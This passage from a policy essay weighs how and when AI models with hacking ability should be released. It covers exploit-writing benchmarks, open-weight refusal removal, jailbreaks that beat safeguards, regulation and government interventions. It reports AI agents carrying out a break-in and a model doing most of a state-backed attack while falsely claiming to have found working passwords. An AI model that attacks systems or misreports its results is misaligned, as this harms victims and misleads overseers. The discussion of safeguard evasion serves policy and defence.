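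*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final training. The other was security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of exploit writing, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences against exploits switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It passes a task if, within three attempts, it makes the program run any code the attacker chooses. A version trained on the full data passed 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version passed 81.0%. Kimi K3 had passed 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi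 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the full training had added to K3's score. The rest of the gain presumably came from general improvement at programming, much as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Moonshot probably couldn't remove most of it without making the model worse at the work customers buy it for.

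The test measures only one part of hacking, which is turning a known flaw into an attack. The model gets a hint, and somebody has already found and published the flaws. The test also seems fairly easy. When American and British government institutes tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, the model never got a program to run code of its choosing, though it had done so on a third of Moonshot's tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. A score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that the model could break into four out of five hardened targets.

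Moonshot's removal of exploit-writing skills from its model seems to have done little harm to ordinary users. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Defenders lost more, because they write exploits too. OpenAI can loosen a safeguard for a verified defender, but a skill removed from the weights is missing for everyone who downloads them until someone restores it.

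Restoring the removed capability is probably feasible. When a developer trains a model to refuse, the knowledge stays in the weights and others only have to disable the refusal. *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) describes how a group called DeAlignAI published a version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed, soon after the original appeared. That version runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. Filtering the training data is a stronger barrier, because someone has to teach the model what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) showed that small models trained from the start without text on biological weapons resisted extensive retraining on that subject. But Moonshot applied its filter only after the model's first pass over the data, and most of the skill remained. Comparison with Moonshot's own unfiltered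 version shows that the missing security tasks add about ten points. A group rich enough to run a three-trillion-parameter model could supply its own tasks. A lone criminal probably couldn't, but would still get the 81% by downloading the model.

OpenAI had tried to measure this danger before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. It retrained the model to hack as well as possible by rewarding it for solving capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to find. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High. A test like this estimates how well a model could hack after others retrain it, while Moonshot's score covers only the model as released.

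In defence of the release, Moonshot said it did not want its published weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it judged K3.1 Pro less capable than closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. It also thinks open weights will help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Moonshot deserves credit for stating a rule that it could be shown to have broken, and for publishing the numbers with and without the filter. But the closed models are released with safeguards, so they are the wrong comparison for attackers whom those safeguards stop. For those attackers, the frontier is the best model they can download, and K3.1 Pro may well advance it.

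### How other open-weight labs decide

Z.ai did roughly the opposite of Moonshot in training and relied on a delay. It rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and on Z.ai's own tests the model was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding and confirming them. The model's ability to exploit flaws also rose more than Z.ai had intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than double the previous model's. Z.ai immediately sold access through its own servers but held the weights back for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested them. Testers can learn what a model can do in two weeks, but not much software can be patched in that time, given that Landolt and colleagues allowed nine weeks for users to install a single fix.

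Licences do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal would ignore them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which lets people use, alter and share the model but requires some companies that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue.

Other developers have kept some weights closed for various reasons. Meta, long the best-known Western publisher of weights, wrote in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyberattack unless it could first reduce the risk. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept its largest, the Max series, on its own servers since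 2025. The most likely reason is commercial, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. In a *Nature* paper on R1 later that year, it acknowledged that others could retrain a public model to remove its protections. It recommended that anyone offering the model as a service add a separate risk control system, but this would not stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

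### The reply: nobody can take it back

Those who favour gating answer that a lab can't undo the release of a model's weights. If Moonshot publishes weights that turn out to be more dangerous than it thought, it can neither recall the copies nor see who is using them, whereas if Anthropic holds a model back for too long, it can still release it later. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that once open models caught up, ransomware gangs could find and use flaws "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find".

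Anthropic made the argument about GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They conceded that defenders could also benefit from GLM-5.3. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding because it sells closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, and he has an interest too, because everyone who runs one needs chips.

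The argument that published weights can't be recalled is sound, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Delay also does permanent harm, because if criminals steal a company's data while it waits for access to a model, a later release can't undo the theft. The danger from published weights also partly fades. Once defenders have scanned a program with GLM-5.3 and fixed what it finds, the model is much less useful for attacking that program, though it remains just as useful against systems that nobody will ever patch, such as old hospital systems.

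The permanence of an open release matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, and Lambert admits he isn't sure. He originally argued that people who fear open weights had made a testable prediction, and that events so far had gone against it. Waiting to see what happens is a reasonable way to settle a factual dispute, but it has a serious drawback as a way to decide whether to publish a more capable model, because if the prediction turns out to be right, the weights will already be public.

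## The case for taking the decision out of the labs' hands

Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic each judged for themselves that their models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Astra and Fable 5 respectively, were safe enough to release. Each company decided how much danger other people should bear from a product it was about to profit from. People who want to take the decision away from the labs see this as the basic problem, and they don't think a more conscientious lab would solve it.

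Some invented figures show why. Suppose that releasing a model two months early earns a lab $500 million but adds $2 billion to the damage hackers do. The lab might lose $100 million of that through lawsuits and departing customers, while hospitals, banks and their insurers pay the rest. The lab is then $400 million better off, but the lab and the victims together are $1.5 billion worse off. (A full account would also count what customers gain from having the model sooner, which could change the answer.)

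If courts made labs pay for all the damage, a lab would lose money on a release like this and would have its own reason to wait. But exploit code doesn't show which model wrote it, so most victims couldn't prove which lab to sue. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is an exception, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. A bad enough attack could also cost more than the lab is worth.

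Somebody without a stake in the release could set the bar or the date, but such a person is hard to find. An official who clears a model gets blamed if criminals use it in a disastrous attack, but nobody blames the official for break-ins that defenders could have stopped with a model still under review. A regulator would therefore probably wait too long where a lab would release too soon. Waiting too long is still better if releasing too soon does more harm, but it isn't obvious that it does when defenders also need the model.

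### From testing to licensing

Governments could take over the decision to different degrees. The options differ most clearly in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Power | What the lab must do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Let people from outside the company test the model | The lab releases it |
| Advance notice | Tell the government, and perhaps hand over the model, a set time before release | The lab releases it when the time is up |
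| Power to block | Comply if the government objects | The lab releases it |
| Licensing | Get permission first | The lab has to wait |

A government can apply the same tests and the same standard of danger whether it has the power to block a release or requires a licence for it. The difference is who has to prove their case, which matters a great deal for hacking ability because the evidence is so often inconclusive. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, it could not confirm or rule out the danger. At that point, a government with only the power to block would have had to prove that the model was dangerous, while under a licensing law OpenAI would have had to prove that it was safe.

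The United States already had a limited form of outside testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and many other leading labs have joined them. Participation is voluntary, and a bad result doesn't oblige a lab to do anything.

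### What the law already requires at release

Three laws set duties for developers of the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU law comes with a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
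| Who has the main duties | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations |
| At release | Publish a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them | Publish a similar report | Code signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards; they can send an interim version and finish it within 15 business days |
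| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Code signatories report within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
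| Can an authority stop a release? | No | No | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

All three mainly make companies explain themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, but it chooses what goes in it. The code of practice lists offensive hacking among the four risks that signatories must always assess, and they promise to go ahead only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable.

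SB 53 also seems not to cover cases where a model writes exploits and a human criminal runs the attack, although this is much of what Anthropic feared from Mythos Preview. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, it counts attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight".

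New York came closest to a law that would decide whether a model could be released. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The European Commission has real power over models already on sale, but companies don't need its approval before releasing one.

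### Washington, June 2026

President Trump had campaigned against regulating AI, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave security agencies 60 days to set up a review of models that can hack and told them to build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

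Developers of covered models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The law firm guide *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes this as access before public release, but under the executive order the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, the makers of Windows and Linux might have waited up to a month longer to start looking for flaws. A May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

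The order also invites developers to choose those trusted partners together with the government. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which a lab would find hard to do alone. The order states that nothing in the review authorises mandatory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the right structure but should have been compulsory.

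Ten days later, on 12 June, the government compelled a lab by another route. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The defenders in Project Glasswing, who had just been given Mythos 5, lost access too. The models came back on 1 July.

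David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

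If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead, but three days on sale was already too long if Sacks was right. Neither side published enough for outsiders to tell who was right.

On 26 June, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier, also objected, warning against departing from Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. Twelve days may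 be long enough to test a model, but most software owners need far longer to install patches.

### A licence without a licensing law

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. No single step created a licence, but after the government shut down Anthropic's models, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, and it waited for permission before selling GPT-5.6 widely.

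The release of GPT-5.6 resembled licensing, since the model stayed restricted until the government acted. But a proper licence also comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and there is no public sign that OpenAI had any of these.

The government has not published the legal basis for the 12 June letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department most likely used its export regulations, which allow it to impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

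How well those regulations fit depends on what the government thinks Anthropic was exporting:

- **The weights.** These are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, including some hacking tools, so an exploit could arguably count. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that a user only has potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not an export.
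- **Use of the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far.

The letter's legal basis was probably weakest for its most important effect, cutting off ordinary foreign users. Anthropic and the government both wanted a quick settlement, so no court decided the question. A future administration could try the same method without knowing whether it is lawful, and the next lab to receive such a letter would have to decide overnight whether to obey.

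### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a similar power in a different form. In an essay published days before the letter, he wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors had found too dangerous, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He expanded this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November.

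Under the first principle, risk assessment, companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. This process would start earlier than under current American law, which mostly applies when a model is released.

The second is compulsory testing by government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations for dangers including hacking and biological weapons. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block both commercial releases and internal training or use if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions.

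The third would embed evaluators in every frontier company. The fourth is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. The fifth would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

Only the second of these directly determines when the public gets a model that can hack. The waiting period would restrict only what a lab does with the model in its own research, so the lab could still sell the model to everyone during it, unless the government blocked the sale.

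Amodei would let states pass stricter rules and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, though he thinks liability alone is not enough. He wants tighter controls on chips and better protection of model weights to stop Chinese labs from gaining on American ones that have slowed down. He also lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, including delaying the training of its next model, but writes that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, because one company defecting would be enough to endanger the public.

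### Too much regulation or too little

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A company with one family of models can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales, while a small firm that adapts many models for different customers would have to pay again for each.

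Sacks is right about how fixed costs work, but a legislature can largely avoid the problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 already does so with its revenue limit, and Amodei's outline is about frontier models. However, a law that applied only to large companies would not cover the small group that stripped the refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash soon after its release.

An exemption doesn't prevent a subtler kind of capture. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and has begun its own 14-day waiting period, so a law like this would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. To judge that, one would have to ask whether they would also stop Anthropic from doing something profitable, and the power to block a release plainly could.

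Anthropic had proposed less strict rules in private. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

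Much would depend on how courts interpreted "imminent" in such a law. Before release, nobody outside the lab has used the model, so there is seldom a particular attack to foresee. Even though Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system, a court might have decided that no billion-dollar attack was imminent. The payment rule is also weak, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the lab even if the fee is fixed.

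Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The draft would create a power to block releases, but a narrow statutory power can make it harder for officials to claim a broad one under an older law. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws.

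Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put proposals from June into legal language and left out things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the text a company circulates becomes the starting point for bargaining, so a weak draft does damage even if its sponsor privately wants more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Amodei's November outline is stronger on two points the critics had attacked, though neither change is in a bill yet. The outline replaces "imminent" risk with "unacceptable" risk and would leave states free to go further.

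Some critics think even the November version is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the tests, the evaluators and the blocking power, but wants AI research paused while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. This estimate is based on median results from a model with very wide uncertainty, and it concerns the pace of AI in general more than the release of hacking tools.

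Amodei wants a procedure for blocking releases that involves no arbitrary judgement calls. Lifland doubts that anyone can write one, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle disputes. He is probably right, since an official would find "unacceptable" at least as hard to apply as OpenAI found "many" in the Astra decision. Lifland still prefers that the government make the judgement calls.

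### Would a government decide better?

The US government has so far been more secretive about its rules for model release than the companies it supervises. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds and at least a summary of their tests. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework and refused to release it. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain it. Conner's open questions in October included which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating labs may share their models with foreign governments.

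The government has a decent reason to keep the test itself secret. A lab that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and the questions might reveal which attacks the government can carry out. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal.

The secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out political motives. In February, months before the Fable order, the Pentagon began a legal fight with Anthropic, which it tried to label a "supply chain risk". When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a rival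 explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without asking the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the launch.

Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party's campaign early access to a new model, or delays one company while letting a competitor go ahead. The James Madison Institute, from the other side of American politics, also expects any choke point to become a political tool. It wants labs to share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, without any new law, while Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

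Conner has the better answer to the Fable case. A purely voluntary system was in place on 12 June, and it did not stop the government from using a law written for other purposes. A statute with a published standard and a judge could at least have forced both sides to show their evidence about the jailbreak. It would also be slower, which is a problem if a model on sale is producing working exploits, so the government would need some power to act first and justify its action within days.

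The state may lack the skill to make these decisions. The Fable decision apparently began with a company's demonstration rather than a government test, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has admitted that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. But official testers don't have to match everything a lab can do. By the end of April, British government testers had noticed that another company's model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, a comparison that no single lab is well placed to make about its rivals. Official testers do need enough staff and computing power to test a model hard in the time they have. Without that, licensing would only delay the release of models waiting to be tested.

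The NSA knows more about hacking than any other American agency, and it also breaks into foreign computers. Leicht's *Locked Down* observed in August that control over AI policy was moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the review covers, and the government may have such a model for a month before any outside defender does. It could use that month to find flaws in other countries' systems and in everyone's browsers. When American agencies find a flaw, they weigh whether to tell the software's maker or keep it for their own operations. If a model finds thousands of flaws, the agencies will be more tempted to keep some of them.

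The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public cannot read those limits. The NSA has an interest in fixing flaws as well as exploiting them, because it also defends government networks. The Shadow Brokers leak showed what can happen when an agency keeps its hacking tools and then loses them. Congress could give the decision to a civilian body such as CAISI and limit the NSA to advising, although CAISI would then depend on the NSA for much of the classified evidence.

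## How much a new model adds to what attackers already have

Delaying a model makes defenders wait for it too, so a delay is worthwhile only if the model would let attackers do things they cannot already do. Attackers have older models, open-weight models, ordinary scanning tools and their own skills, and the richest can buy exploits from specialists. Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies this year with what they have and 1,010 with the new model. Holding it back would prevent 10 break-ins, compared with 2,000 if the second figure were 3,000.

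Nobody can observe both how much harm attackers do with a new model and how much they would have done without it, because a lab either releases the model or doesn't. People instead argue from tests, which labs and governments can run before a release, and from records of real attacks, which come afterwards.

### Tests of exploit writing

In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. The evidence is much better for exploiting.

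Anthropic's older model Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, the model starts with 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 found and works in an isolated environment containing the engine.

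Many of the 181 Firefox exploits must be variations on the same flaws, because there were only 50 categories of crash. The model also didn't have to find the flaws or get past the browser's other defences, and anyone who had updated Firefox was already safe. But the test is a good comparison of the two models, because both did the same task for the same company. An attacker who had been relying on something like Opus 4.6 would have gained a great deal from the new model.

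Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models could find the flaws themselves. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. That is a low success rate, but an attacker needs to take control of only one program that the victim uses.

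The gain may be largest for people with little skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote, and Anthropic's engineers are unusually good at using its models. But the cost would not have deterred many criminal groups. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

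### Simulated attacks on whole networks

An attacker with a working exploit still has to move from machine to machine, find passwords and reach whatever is worth stealing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of the whole process on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

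Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. How much Mythos Preview adds depends on who is using it. A skilled attacker could have Opus 4.6 do the first half of the attack and then do the rest by hand, so the six extra steps save some time. A novice who gets stuck at step 16 gains nothing from Opus 4.6, but can sometimes take over the whole network with Mythos Preview.

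The institute allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. At the price Anthropic set in April, an attempt would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the split between input and output tokens. That may be no cheaper than paying an expert for 20 hours, but most people who want to break into a company can't hire one.

This network was easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. In a second simulation, of an industrial control system, the model got stuck on the office computers and never reached the machinery.

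### Astra and the problem of known answers

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and, with the standard defences switched on, earns points for each of 16 abilities it gains over the program, up to running arbitrary code.

Because the flaws were already public, Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack, which is hard to explain by memory.

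Neither test included a defender watching for the attack. OpenAI ran Astra with the looser limits of Daybreak Blue, so the results show what an approved defender, or an attacker who had got past the safeguards, could do with it, not what an ordinary customer could. For the release decision, a comparison with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai was selling by then, would have been more useful than OpenAI's comparison with Sol, because it would have better shown what Astra could add for attackers. Astra's advantage over GLM-5.3 is probably large, but the perfect score can't show how large.

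### Seven months ahead, at one of two skills

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tries to separate what was new in Mythos Preview from what was already possible. The researchers combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

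On this estimate, the trend alone would have produced a model as good at writing exploits in about November 2026, so an open release in April would have given attackers the ability roughly seven months early. (In fact GLM-5.3 went on sale in August, so seven months may be too long.)

Epoch AI also explains why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. One of these two problems probably explains why British government testers had found the two models roughly tied by the end of April. The partners' version later completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

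The best models were already close to the maximum score on every test of finding flaws that Epoch AI could identify, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 well-known organisations recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and an older model with the same budget would also have found many flaws. A fair test would give the new and older models the same code and budget.

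Two searches of Firefox come fairly close to such a comparison. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found. Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early Mythos Preview had found, according to a statement by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, reproduced in Willison (2026). The second total is about two and a half times the first, even though an AI model had recently searched the browser, but the two searches may have differed in effort. The two models differed about ninetyfold at writing exploits.

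The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much weaker. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, though, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That would help attackers as well as defenders with thousands of reports to check.

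### Can small models find the same flaws?

Some sceptics go further than Epoch AI and say that cheap models could have found what Mythos Preview found. Their main evidence is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort. Fort has a commercial interest in the answer because he works at AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws.

Fort showed eight smaller models, most of them open, the code relevant to the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model explained it completely. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, labelled the OpenBSD code safe.

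The models had a lot of help. Fort gave them the one function that contained the flaw and explained that its data came from the network. In a discussion thread opened by evelinag (2026), a reader pointed out that AISLE admitted it often added hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior", which is the key to the OpenBSD flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same criticism. By contrast, Mythos Preview had started with the whole program and an instruction to find a vulnerability.

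A follow-up test was worse for Fort's argument. At a reader's suggestion, he showed six models the FreeBSD code before and after the fix, three times each. They reported a flaw in the unfixed code in all 18 runs, but were right about the fixed code in only 6. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the safe ones would report the real flaw along with more than 6,600 false alarms.

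Fort accepts that his tests do not show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own. He argues that a good surrounding system can choose the code and filter out the mistakes, so the system matters more than the model. AISLE's record is better evidence for this than his tests are. Since mid-2025 it has used various companies' models to find more than 180 flaws that others have confirmed, in over 30 projects. Fort made this point in a reply under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, complaining that people confused his toy experiments with AISLE's results on real software.

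Experts could already find serious flaws with ordinary models, and a state or a well-organised gang could presumably build something like AISLE's system, but a novice couldn't. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, both Fort's report and a second replication left open the possibility that Mythos had an advantage in writing exploits, as distinct from finding flaws.

If that is right, a lab has a good reason to withhold exploit writing, especially from people with little skill, and a much weaker reason to withhold a tool that only finds flaws. The labs' current products roughly follow this division, since customers without special approval can use them to check their own code for flaws but not to write exploits.

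### What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers were using AI well before April 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the same tool to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. OpenAI's reports from the same year mostly described attackers using its models to do familiar things faster. The International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026, as foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos*.

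Both sides can cite these cases. They show that attackers will use a hacking model if they can get one, which is evidence that the danger is real. They also show that attackers could do a lot with models that labs had released without much hesitation.

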